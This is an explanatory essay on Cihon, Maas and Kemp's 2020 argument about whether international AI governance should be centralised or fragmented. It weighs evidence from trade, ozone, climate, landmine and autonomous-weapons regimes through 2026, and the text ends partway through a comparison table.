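# Centralised or fragmented international AI governance: the argument of Cihon, Maas and Kemp

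## What did Cihon, Maas and Kemp ask, and what do their terms mean?

International AI governance consists of the treaties, standards, forums and organisations through which states, companies and others try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation is in charge of it. Many United Nations agencies have their own AI programmes, standards bodies write technical rules, and groups of countries agree on principles. Scholars of international relations have long debated whether having many separate bodies is a weakness or a strength in fields such as trade and the environment.

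Three researchers asked that question about AI in two papers published in 2020. The first, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), is an eight-page paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held in New York that February. Peter Cihon then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Matthijs Maas belonged to the same centre and to the law faculty in Copenhagen, and Luke Kemp to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Fragmentation and the Future* by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) appeared later that year in the journal *Global Policy*. It keeps the conference paper's two recommendations almost word for word and adds an application to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the three define as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply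 than human workers.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one, once locked in, could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected governance to stay fragmented for the time being anyway, so they advised closely monitoring whether the existing bodies organise themselves or fall short.

### The setting in 2019 and 2020

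By then, many international bodies were working on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2019) and over 35 other UN agencies and bodies compiled a report on AI activities across the UN system. (The 2025 edition, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers 729 projects and 53 UN entities.) Outside that report, as Cihon and colleagues describe, the International Organisation for Standardisation and the UN's shipping and aviation agencies had rules or working groups under way. States were updating the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to cover self-driving vehicles. They were also negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Cihon and colleagues doubted that these efforts would achieve much, because many of the organisations had patchy membership, had been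 founded for other purposes and could not enforce rules effectively.

One attempt to create a more central body had just met resistance. In June 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of Canada and France, announced that they wanted an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Its mandate, published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, was to write reports and assessments at its members' request and look for gaps in what others were doing. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reported for WIRED that six of the G7 countries supported the plan and only the United States held out. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate work at the OECD, an organisation of 36 advanced economies. By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat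 planned at the OECD.

Cihon and colleagues describe this as a rejection at the G7 and a US veto, which is perhaps a little strong. The G7 leaders acknowledged the partnership at their Biarritz summit in August 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The United States withheld its support at that point, but it joined as a founding member when the partnership started in 2020, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

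Scholars had meanwhile split over how to coordinate AI governance. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a new International Artificial Intelligence Organization, where governments, companies and academics would discuss AI and set standards together. They argued that AI's effects cross borders, so separate national rules will conflict, and that it is better to coordinate the rules from the beginning than to live with the conflicts. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, preferred looser bodies they called governance coordinating committees. They were concerned that governments' usual ways of overseeing emerging technologies were too slow, which left a "pacing gap". The split has lasted, and Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published around the time of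 the Paris AI summit of February 2025, still calls consolidation premature.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp had already taken a side in this dispute. In February 2019, they and four colleagues sent advice to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Their submission, *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, 2019), recommended a dedicated and well-resourced AI regime under the UN. This could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the World Trade Organization (WTO), or a subsidiary body like the UN Environment Programme. The submission also suggested an intergovernmental panel to forecast AI progress and a UN organisation for AI research.

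In their submission, Kemp and colleagues hardly discuss what could go wrong with a central body. They even recommend the voting model of the International Labour Organization, which gives votes to groups other than states. A year later, Cihon, Maas and Kemp cite that organisation's difficulty in reforming its procedures as a warning. They never retract the earlier advice, and their 2020 conclusion leaves room for it, but their discussion of the drawbacks of centralisation is new.

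### Regimes, centralisation and fragmentation

Cihon and colleagues use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's definition of a regime as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. A regime is broader than an organisation. The trade regime, for example, includes the WTO but also its members' expectations of one another, such as the most-favoured-nation principle, under which a country must treat all WTO members equally.

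Centralisation is the degree to which one international institution governs an issue. Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions in one issue area that differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime complex is a network of three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and interactions that may cause problems. For instance, a self-driving car may fall under a road-traffic treaty, technical standards and privacy rules, with no guarantee that the three are compatible.

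Writers on the subject do not strictly separate these terms. Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, treat "regime complex" and "polycentricity" (governance by many independent centres that adjust to one another) as alternative ways of framing fragmentation. The terms also imply approval or disapproval. "Fragmented" sounds worse than "decentralised", though both may describe the same set of institutions. Cihon and colleagues recognise this problem and try to use the terms analytically.

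Cihon, Maas and Kemp use trade as their example of a highly centralised field and the environment as their example of a much less centralised one. Neither is fully centralised or fully fragmented. Countries sign regional and bilateral trade agreements alongside the WTO's rules. The environment has hundreds of treaties, and when two of them overlap nobody has to cede responsibility to the UN Environment Programme, but the programme has helped to bring about new treaties. In a world without a global government, some fragmentation will always remain. *Governance Fragmentation* makes the more general point that the two endpoints are politically unrealistic ideal types, so one can only call a field more or less fragmented than another field, or than the same field at an earlier date. The practical question about AI is therefore whether to change how centralised its governance is, and by how much.

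### Three things that "centralised" can mean

Cihon and colleagues' definition could still cause confusion because it covers "coordination, oversight and/or regulation" of "a set of AI policy issues". A modest coordinating office and a powerful regulator would both qualify, and the set of issues could be large or small. It helps to separate the number of institutions, the range of AI issues each one covers, and its authority over states. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) provide a basis for these distinctions in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They treat as separate dimensions whether governance centres on one authoritative institution, whether a regulation covers one policy area or several, and whether it is hard or soft law.

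Authority can be broken down further. Following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, Erdélyi and Goldsmith call law hard when its rules are precise (or can be made so) and binding, and a third party has the power to interpret and enforce them. Law that is weak in any of these respects is softer.

The proposed AI panel shows that a body can cover a wide range of issues and still have little authority. Its mandate ran from scientific advances to human rights and geopolitics. But its advice would not have been binding, as WIRED noted, and it would have had no means to regulate companies.

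The opposite combination is a strong body for a single AI issue. Suppose states set up an organisation with the power to inspect and forbid lethal autonomous weapons. Governance of those weapons would be highly centralised, but AI governance as a whole would stay divided, since existing institutions would still handle road vehicles, ethical guidelines and telecommunications standards. It would even be slightly more fragmented by a simple count of institutions, because there would be one more.

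These distinctions matter because the arguments about centralisation do not all concern the same thing. A poor country that cannot afford to send delegates to ten forums gains from having fewer, whether or not those that remain have any authority. A body does need authority to influence what powerful states do, and that authority is also much of the reason those states are reluctant to join. Someone who calls for "a central AI body" without saying which of the three they mean can easily claim the benefits of one version while defending another.

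### Is AI a single policy area at all?

One objection to asking whether AI governance should be centralised is that AI is a collection of disparate technologies, with different risks in different industries, so it makes no sense to regulate it as one thing. Cihon and colleagues cite a 2016 Stanford report for this view and call it "important but not entirely convincing". They concede that the field has no settled definition of AI and that a manageable scope will be hard to set. But they reply that energy and the environment also have unclear boundaries, yet many countries have a ministry for each, and that problems of definition have played little part in the debates over centralising those fields.

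The reply about ministries works against the claim that a field needs sharp borders before anyone can govern it. It works less well against the other half of the objection, about differing risks. A ministry can handle very different tasks because it answers to one government, which can settle its internal disputes and change its remit by law. No international organisation has a comparable authority above it. One of the two ministries in the reply is for the environment, which is also the paper's leading example of a field that states have left decentralised at the international level. The ministries therefore show that a government can bring a loosely bounded field into one body, but not that some 190 governments would do so or that the result would be coherent.

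I think most readers will find a better reply in Cihon, Maas and Kemp's remark that a central body need not cover everything. It could take on a subset of linked issues, such as the high-risk ones (AI in cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, other advanced military uses and HLMI). Or it could govern what many uses of AI have in common, such as large-scale computing hardware or software libraries. Such a body does not require AI to be one policy area, but it centralises only the part it covers. It would also still face problems of definition. Tallberg and colleagues report that the negotiators on autonomous weapons had struggled to agree on what such a weapon is and had only a preliminary working definition.

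### Reasoning from historical cases

Cihon and colleagues weigh centralisation using six considerations, of which two favour it, two count against it and two depend on design. For each, they take one or more episodes from the history of international institutions and ask whether something similar could happen with AI. They choose the episodes themselves and do not test statistically whether the more centralised regimes in a sample performed better or worse.

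A single well-documented case can show that something is possible, and often how it happened. Many separate trade agreements coalesced into the WTO, for example, so fragmented governance can become centralised. But we can't learn how often this happens from a handful of chosen cases. Historians also mostly study institutions that were actually founded, since proposals that failed in negotiation leave much less evidence. Readers may therefore come away thinking that central bodies are easier to found than they are.

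Establishing causes is harder still, because trade and environmental governance differ in much besides structure. It would be rash to attribute the WTO's strength to centralisation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp raise this doubt themselves. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO had the express support of the United States, and may simply have "manifested state power in institutional form". If that is right, an AI organisation with the same structure but no such backer would not have the same power. States with a technological lead had broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, which suggests that such backing might be hard to find.

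According to a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), people who propose models from other fields for AI governance have seldom examined in detail whether those models are relevant. Cihon and colleagues do set an AI example beside each historical one, and they sometimes explain why the comparison should hold. For instance, a few states have far more at stake in AI than the rest, and private companies know more about it than governments do. Both conditions have slowed agreement on earlier technologies. But the paper is only eight pages long, and most of these comparisons get just a sentence or two.

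They also argue in general terms, and are "agnostic" about what a central body would look like, though they conclude that the outcome depends on its exact design. The founders of an AI organisation can therefore learn from the cases to avoid particular mistakes, but the cases cannot show whether a given proposal would do better than the fragmented system it is meant to replace. Cihon, Maas and Kemp leave that comparison to later work, once there are more specific proposals.

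## What can a single institution do better, and where does it fail?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp give two reasons for centralising AI governance. A central body would have more political power, and it would be cheaper to run and easier to take part in. They also argue that central institutions are slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to combine wide membership with strict rules. Much of their evidence on both sides comes from trade and the ozone layer, and events since 2020 are relevant to both.

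### Political power

Cihon and colleagues argue that an institution has more influence over its member states and competing organisations when it holds most of the authority over a field. Their main example is the WTO's "chilling effect" on environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

WTO members may not discriminate between one another's goods. If an environmental treaty requires its parties to refuse certain imports from non-parties, a non-party that belongs to the WTO can file a complaint there. The treaty's parties must then show that the restriction falls under an exception for environmental measures. Most environmental treaties avoid courts and sanctions altogether, but parties that lose at the WTO may face trade retaliation, and negotiators know this when they draft environmental treaties.

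Cihon and colleagues draw here on *The Big Chill* (2004) by the political scientist Robyn Eckersley. Her earlier conference paper, *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003), describes how talks on a treaty about trade in genetically modified organisms collapsed in Cartagena in February 1999 because states disagreed about how it would relate to WTO rules. A UN official told Eckersley that a number of countries kept arguing that those rules stood in the way. States agreed on the treaty in 2000, but Eckersley thinks its trade restrictions were weaker than they would otherwise have been.

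This is decent evidence that negotiators used the WTO as an argument, but it is harder to tell whether the WTO changed the result. The main opponents of tight restrictions were large exporters of crops and biotechnology, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had reason to resist with or without the WTO. By 2003 nobody had formally challenged an environmental treaty at the WTO, and its adjudicators had upheld a revised US ban on shrimp caught without devices to protect sea turtles. Eckersley replies that the continuing right to bring a challenge was enough to make negotiators cautious.

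Counting the chilling effect in favour of centralisation is also a little odd, since Eckersley presents it as a harm to the environment. The case shows that a strong central body can influence neighbouring fields, which could help or hurt AI governance. If a group of states agreed to stop selling advanced AI chips to countries outside their AI treaty, the WTO might have a chilling effect on that treaty, unless those states could rely on the national security exception.

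The WTO's power has proved less secure than Cihon and colleagues implied. In February 2020 they called its power and track record "so formidable", without mentioning that its court of appeal, the Appellate Body, had stopped functioning two months earlier. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Appointments require consensus, and the United States had blocked them until fewer than three members were left. The EU's diplomats date the end of guaranteed binding, two-tier dispute settlement to 11 December 2019 in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). A government that loses before a first panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void".

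All seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body were vacant in April 2026, according to Third World Network. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling them, as reported in the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that were not in the agreements. It cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

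This is consistent with Eckersley's account of the 1990s. Some of the WTO's influence may have survived the paralysis of its appeal body, since the EU still insisted in July 2026 that its carbon border measure complies with WTO rules, though that is an easy claim to make. But the paralysis fits the earlier doubt that the WTO's influence may simply have been American power. Centralisation also made the obstruction easier. One member could disable appeals for everyone because there was only one appeal body and every member had to consent to its appointments.

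Cihon and colleagues contrast this with environmental governance, where no central authority can settle conflicts between treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as replacements. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol was therefore promoting gases that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change was meant to limit.

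The parties to the Montreal Protocol resolved this with the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs. Cihon and colleagues date the amendment to 2015, but the parties adopted it on 15 October 2016, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). The Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. Almost all parties have met their first targets.

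The HFC case shows that separate regimes can work against each other for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that a central body would have prevented this. In 1987 the ozone negotiators had no climate treaty to contradict. The chemicals they were replacing were strong greenhouse gases, so the switch also slowed global warming. The parties eventually fixed the problem by amending an existing treaty.

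A powerful central body for AI might be able to forecast developments and adjust policy across many fields at once, but it would still need states to follow its lead. Eckersley notes that the WTO attracted members with the prospect of expanding markets. An AI organisation would need to offer a comparable incentive, perhaps access to chips or advanced models.

### Efficiency and participation

A government that wants a say in environmental policy has to deal with hundreds of agreements, some of them overlapping, a problem lawyers call treaty congestion. Each agreement has its own meetings, reporting duties and secretariat. Wealthy states can afford to send staff to all the meetings. Poorer states have to choose which to attend, and they have no say in the rules that other countries set at the rest.

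Cihon and colleagues saw the same thing beginning in AI. Meetings took place at the same time in different parts of the world, which is a heavy burden for civil society groups. If companies can afford to attend and their critics cannot, regulatory capture becomes more likely. Each organisation also had to find its own machine-learning experts, who were in high demand.

Lower cost seems to me the most straightforward argument for centralisation, though Cihon and colleagues put no figures on it. How much a merger would save depends on what it removes. The WTO has one headquarters but many committees, and in 2003 its members were discussing eco-labels in at least two of them. A small delegation in Geneva saves on air fares, but it still needs someone who understands each subject and is free when the committee meets.

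A single forum can also exclude people more thoroughly than a scattered system does. According to Eckersley, WTO members held that non-governmental organisations could not be directly involved in the WTO's work. WTO officials could attend meetings of environmental treaties just by expressing an interest, but WTO members regularly blocked those treaties' secretariats from attending WTO meetings. This was partly because of a dispute unrelated to the environment, which affected every WTO committee. The United States and Israel had blocked the Arab League from becoming an observer, and states sympathetic to the League then blocked other organisations in return.

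The argument that a single institution makes participation cheaper holds for governments that already have a seat, but only conditionally for everyone else. For civil society groups to benefit, an AI organisation's rules would have to give them the right to attend, and the organisation would probably have to pay for some of their travel.

### Slowness and brittleness

Cihon and colleagues argue that central institutions take a long time to set up. They also argue that these institutions, once they exist, may be captured or fail to adapt. Their main evidence for the first claim is a comparison of two rounds of tariff negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%.

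The full series appears in VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, where the economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose summarise their research:

| Round | Start | Length in months | Average tariff cut | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva I | 1947 | 8 | 26% | 19 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 8 | 3% | 20 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 8 | 4% | 33 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 16 | 3% | 35 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 10 | 4% | 40 |
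| Kennedy | 1963 | 42 | 37% | 74 |
| Tokyo | 1974 | 74 | 33% | 84 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 91 | 38% | 125 |

Rounds did get longer as membership grew, but the two that Cihon and colleagues picked are not directly comparable. The tariff cuts for the first five rounds are those of the United States alone, while the later figures cover industrial countries in general. The agenda had also grown. G20's *Advancing the MTS* (2015) describes a limited tariff agreement that grew into a multi-issue economic one, and much of that growth came in the Uruguay Round. Its negotiators also dealt with services, agriculture and intellectual property, and they founded the WTO, so it is unsurprising that the round took longer than 8 months.

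Small rounds of trade talks did not reliably achieve much either. At Annecy, 20 countries cut tariffs by 3% in 8 months. The Kennedy Round had 74 members and took 42 months, but it cut tariffs more than twice as much per year of negotiation. The figures come originally from *Why is it so difficult?* by Martin and Patrick Messerlin (2007), who thought the WTO had coped reasonably well with its growing membership.

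Moser and Rose offer better evidence than the eight tariff rounds, which are too few to generalise from. They studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months to negotiate on average. Talks lasted significantly longer when they involved more countries, especially countries in different regions. This supports the claim that large groups are slow, but it does not quite establish that centralisation is slow, since a fragmented system can also contain bodies with nearly every state as a member. The tariff rounds do not establish it either, because they all took place under the same central agreement and so cannot be compared with rounds under a less centralised one.

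The Kyoto Protocol raises a similar difficulty. Cihon and colleagues say that it took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. (The second figure is slightly high, as states adopted it in December 1997 and it took effect in February 2005.) The Paris Agreement, with broader obligations for developing countries, took effect less than eleven months after its adoption. Both belong to the UN climate regime, so the degree of centralisation can't explain the difference. Kyoto set binding emission targets for rich countries and could not take effect until enough of them had ratified it. Once the United States had refused, the protocol needed Russia's ratification, which was still pending when Eckersley wrote in 2003.

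Even so, slowness is a serious worry for AI. If states had begun negotiating when Cihon and colleagues presented their paper, and taken as long as the Uruguay Round, they would finish in September 2027. ChatGPT appeared less than three years into that period. Companies and leading states would meanwhile have established their own practices, and a late treaty might do little more than ratify them.

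A single institution can be brittle once established, because lobbying is cheaper when there is only one organisation to influence. Cihon and colleagues cite "undue corporate influence" in the World Health Organization (WHO) during the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, though in their summary table they write only that the WHO was accused of it. Critics alleged that drug companies had swayed its decisions, but a review committee convened by the WHO reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance. The episode supports the more modest claim that suspicion alone can damage a central body when there is no comparable one to turn to. Cihon and colleagues concede that many parallel bodies are vulnerable in another way, because only powerful interests can send people to all of them.

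Cihon, Maas and Kemp's example of failure to adapt is the International Labour Organization (ILO) and its stalled reforms of the 1990s. Employers' and workers' organisations vote there alongside governments, and groups with a guaranteed vote would understandably be wary of changes that might dilute it. An AI organisation that gave today's leading companies formal seats could have the same trouble if other companies, or other kinds of AI, became more important. But the ILO is a better example of inertia than of collapse, since it survived and in 1998 adopted a new declaration on fundamental rights at work.

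Cihon and colleagues add that an institution's failure matters more when many issues depend on it. They say all the institutions in a decentralised system would have to break or stop innovating at once for the system to fail similarly. This is true only if the institutions can stand in for one another.

Suppose three AI bodies each fail independently with probability 0.3. If all three cover the same issue, it goes uncovered only when all of them fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If instead one body covers autonomous weapons, another cyberattacks and the third self-driving cars, with no overlap, the probability that at least one issue goes uncovered is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.657.

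A single body covering all three issues, with the same 0.3 chance of failing, would leave a gap less often than the three specialists, but when it failed, all three issues would be uncovered. The expected number of uncovered issues is 0.9 either way, so which arrangement is better depends on whether one total failure is worse than several partial ones. Having three bodies all do the same job is the safest arrangement, but it is also the kind of duplication that, according to the efficiency argument, we should eliminate.

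It is also generous to assume that the bodies fail independently, because AI bodies rely on the same few governments for money and the same few companies for information. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a common cause, such as a great power withdrawing its cooperation, makes all three bodies fail. If each otherwise fails independently with probability 0.125, its overall chance of failure is still 0.3. But the chance that all three fail together rises from 0.027 to about 0.20, which removes much of the protection from having several bodies.

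### Breadth versus depth

It is usually hard for an agreement to have both many members and strict commitments. Cihon and colleagues accept that this holds for all multilateral agreements, but they think the problem is worse for a central body because its purpose is to make strong rules that apply to everyone.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the 2015 Paris Agreement as an example. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and negotiators did not expect it to approve a demanding one on climate. They therefore chose a "pledge and review" structure, in which each country sets its own target and reports on its progress, with few legal obligations. This allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote, but the weaker terms applied to every other party as well.

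The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Nearly every other country remains a party. The case illustrates the trade-off between strong commitments and wide participation, and the US withdrawals make it a stronger warning. Negotiators accepted permanently weaker commitments to secure a member whose participation then changed with its presidents. It is less clear that a fragmented approach would have done better. Cihon and colleagues mention the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership, which some scholars credit with securing commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. Those commitments were also voluntary, and far fewer countries made them.

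The ozone regime is a counterexample, which Cihon and colleagues acknowledge both widened and deepened. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties. González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, call the ozone layer the only planetary system that humans have endangered and then begun to restore.

The Montreal Protocol attracted members partly by restricting trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products containing them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty lost customers, and a company gained little by moving its factory there. Eckersley calls these restrictions a powerful incentive to join.

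The regime also required less of poorer countries at first and helped them pay for compliance. Under the Kigali Amendment, most rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Developing countries begin with a freeze in 2024 or 2028 and take their final step in 2045 or 2047, according to Cooling Post's *Tunisia latest to ratify Kigali*. A Multilateral Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of their plans in 91 countries.

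Finally, the parties began in 1987 with a short list of chemicals and added others through amendments that each country could ratify in its own time. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 were still bound by the earlier commitments they had accepted.

This suggests that the trade-off between breadth and depth is less rigid than the Paris case implies, at least for a body with a narrow task. Some of the conditions would be hard to reproduce for AI. Industry could develop substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, but a country that gives up a powerful AI system may have no equivalent replacement. On Eckersley's account, the WTO has also since discouraged trade restrictions of this kind. If that is right, one powerful central regime has made it harder for later treaties to escape the trade-off.

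Cihon and colleagues instead suggest a critical-mass agreement, in which the states whose participation matters most start without waiting for the rest. For military AI, negotiators could split a comprehensive treaty into separate ones on testing standards, liability and limits on use. A powerful state that would reject the comprehensive treaty might still ratify one or two of the separate ones.

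In 2020 a group of WTO members set up an interim arrangement to hear appeals among themselves while the Appellate Body could not. By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members and covered 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, Japan and the EU had joined, but the United States, which caused the Appellate Body's paralysis, had not. The arrangement therefore restores appeals for disputes between its members, but not for disputes with the United States.

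Smaller agreements can also meet resistance when their members want to bring them into a central organisation. The whole WTO membership must consent before one is added to the WTO's rules. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform* (2026) notes that the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries said nothing positive about such agreements in 2026, although two-thirds of its members had joined one on investment.

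The critical mass of countries needed to govern AI may be very small but still hard to assemble. An agreement on the most advanced systems could leave out most governments and lose little of its immediate effect, but without the United States or China it would miss much of what it was meant to govern, however many other countries signed.

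## Can separate institutions coordinate themselves?

If the leading AI powers will not join a central body, governments will have to rely on existing institutions and whatever they add to them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted such a regime complex instead of a "single, tidy, institutional solution". Whether it can work depends largely on forum shopping and policy coordination. Cihon, Maas and Kemp list these as the last two of their six considerations and think each could count for or against centralisation.

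### Forum shopping

A government is forum shopping when it picks the institution most likely to give it the result it wants. Cihon and colleagues list four ways to do this: moving an issue to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once to make them compete. Sometimes a government picks a weak forum to satisfy people at home without changing anything.

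Cihon, Maas and Kemp's main example is intellectual property. In the 1970s developing countries used the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a majority, to press for easier access to patented technology. Developed countries tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and then into the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). The resulting agreement required WTO members to protect patents for at least 20 years, and a country that broke the rules could face trade retaliation. Developing countries had protested, but the agreement came in a package with access to rich countries' markets.

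Cihon and colleagues conclude that forum shopping depends on power and that the United States has led most successful attempts. Weaker states can try it too. After the WTO's patent rules took effect, developing countries took their complaints about drug prices to health and human rights bodies. In 2001 the WTO's members declared that the rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

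The intellectual property case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a central body can deter forum shopping. Developed countries took the issue to the trade regime because it was centralised and had strong enforcement. Governments might similarly try to bring data protection or copyright under the rules of a powerful AI organisation. They could also still take AI issues to the WTO or the telecommunications union, unless those bodies gave up their own work on AI.

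The landmine ban is the more encouraging example. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Changing the forum worked because supporters no longer needed their opponents' consent. It also left the opponents outside the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

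That weakness has become more serious. According to Swissinfo, several countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left after Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, had used mines extensively in Ukraine. The ban still holds for most of the world, but these five countries near Russia decided that it was too risky to observe it when Russia did not.

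### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The convention now has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. According to Amnesty International, its 2021 review conference failed to reach agreement, notably because of opposition from Russia and the United States. Campaigners suggested a separate process, which activists were already threatening when Cihon and colleagues wrote their paper.

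The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and supporters of a treaty had some momentum. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

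The parties at the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

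Accounts also differ on who blocked formal negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia did. A Swissinfo article quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had supported. The parties now have two years to draft a text, and any of them can still refuse to adopt it.

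The discussion has continued in Geneva while spreading to other forums. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that it expanded to New York in 2025. Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the General Assembly as a more flexible venue, and says that groups of states in Latin America and Africa have issued joint calls for regulation. The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on military AI, which has met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña and is due to meet in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security reports that the organisers left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and that some invited states did not attend.

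No country has yet done for autonomous weapons what Canada did for landmines in 1996, when it invited other countries to negotiate a ban outside the UN talks in Geneva. The nearly 100 countries that support a binding ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, but probably without the countries furthest ahead in building them. Such a treaty could still set a standard and put pressure on countries that don't join. Staying in Geneva keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, but also lets either of them veto a ban.

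### Coordination without a central authority

A central body can reduce conflicting mandates and give states an obvious place to settle their differences. But Cihon and colleagues describe how separate institutions can also coordinate from the bottom up. The parties to the UN climate convention, for instance, have often asked other organisations to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields. Secretariats also talk to one another without needing orders from above.

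Supporters of polycentric governance go further and argue that many independent centres can do better than one. Cihon and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who made this argument about climate change. Some centres can start without waiting for a global agreement and choose rules that suit local conditions. Centres can also try different policies and copy the ones that work. For example, if several countries required different safety tests for self-driving cars, regulators could compare accident rates after a few years and adopt the best test.

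This argument assumes that somebody compares the results and that failures stay local. Accident records make the comparison fairly easy for cars. It would be much harder for rules meant to prevent a rare disaster, because several years without one would be weak evidence of which rules were better. A dangerous AI system could also harm countries that had no part in the experiment. Cihon and colleagues add that computing power and machine-learning expertise are highly concentrated, which lets great powers dominate a supposedly free market of institutions.

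Cihon, Maas and Kemp use trade as their example of separate arrangements growing together. GATT began in 1948 as a provisional agreement. Governments then negotiated further agreements on particular subjects, though often only some countries signed them. In 1995 the WTO brought GATT and most of these agreements into one system. This took 47 years, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that forum shopping and inaction prevailed for much of that time. They overstate the result when they say regional and bilateral treaties "all coalesced" into the WTO, since governments kept many of these treaties and have signed hundreds more.

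The move from the GATT to the WTO was also probably not self-organisation. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the original GATT when they joined the WTO, so any country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The last step relied on pressure from the strongest members. AI institutions might merge similarly if the United States and China both wanted it, but that condition is hard to meet.

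Political scientists have since tried to explain why some regime complexes work better than others. On one account, two features matter most. The first is hierarchy: whether the institutions accept that one of them has the authority to set definitive rules. The second is differentiation: whether they do different jobs or could replace one another. Hierarchy discourages conflicting rules, and differentiation leaves governments with fewer places to shop. The two can vary separately:

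| | One institution has recognised authority over others | No institution has such authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions do different jobs** | Financial regulation: little forum shopping, strong pressure to comply | Climate change: many specialised bodies, patchy emission cuts |
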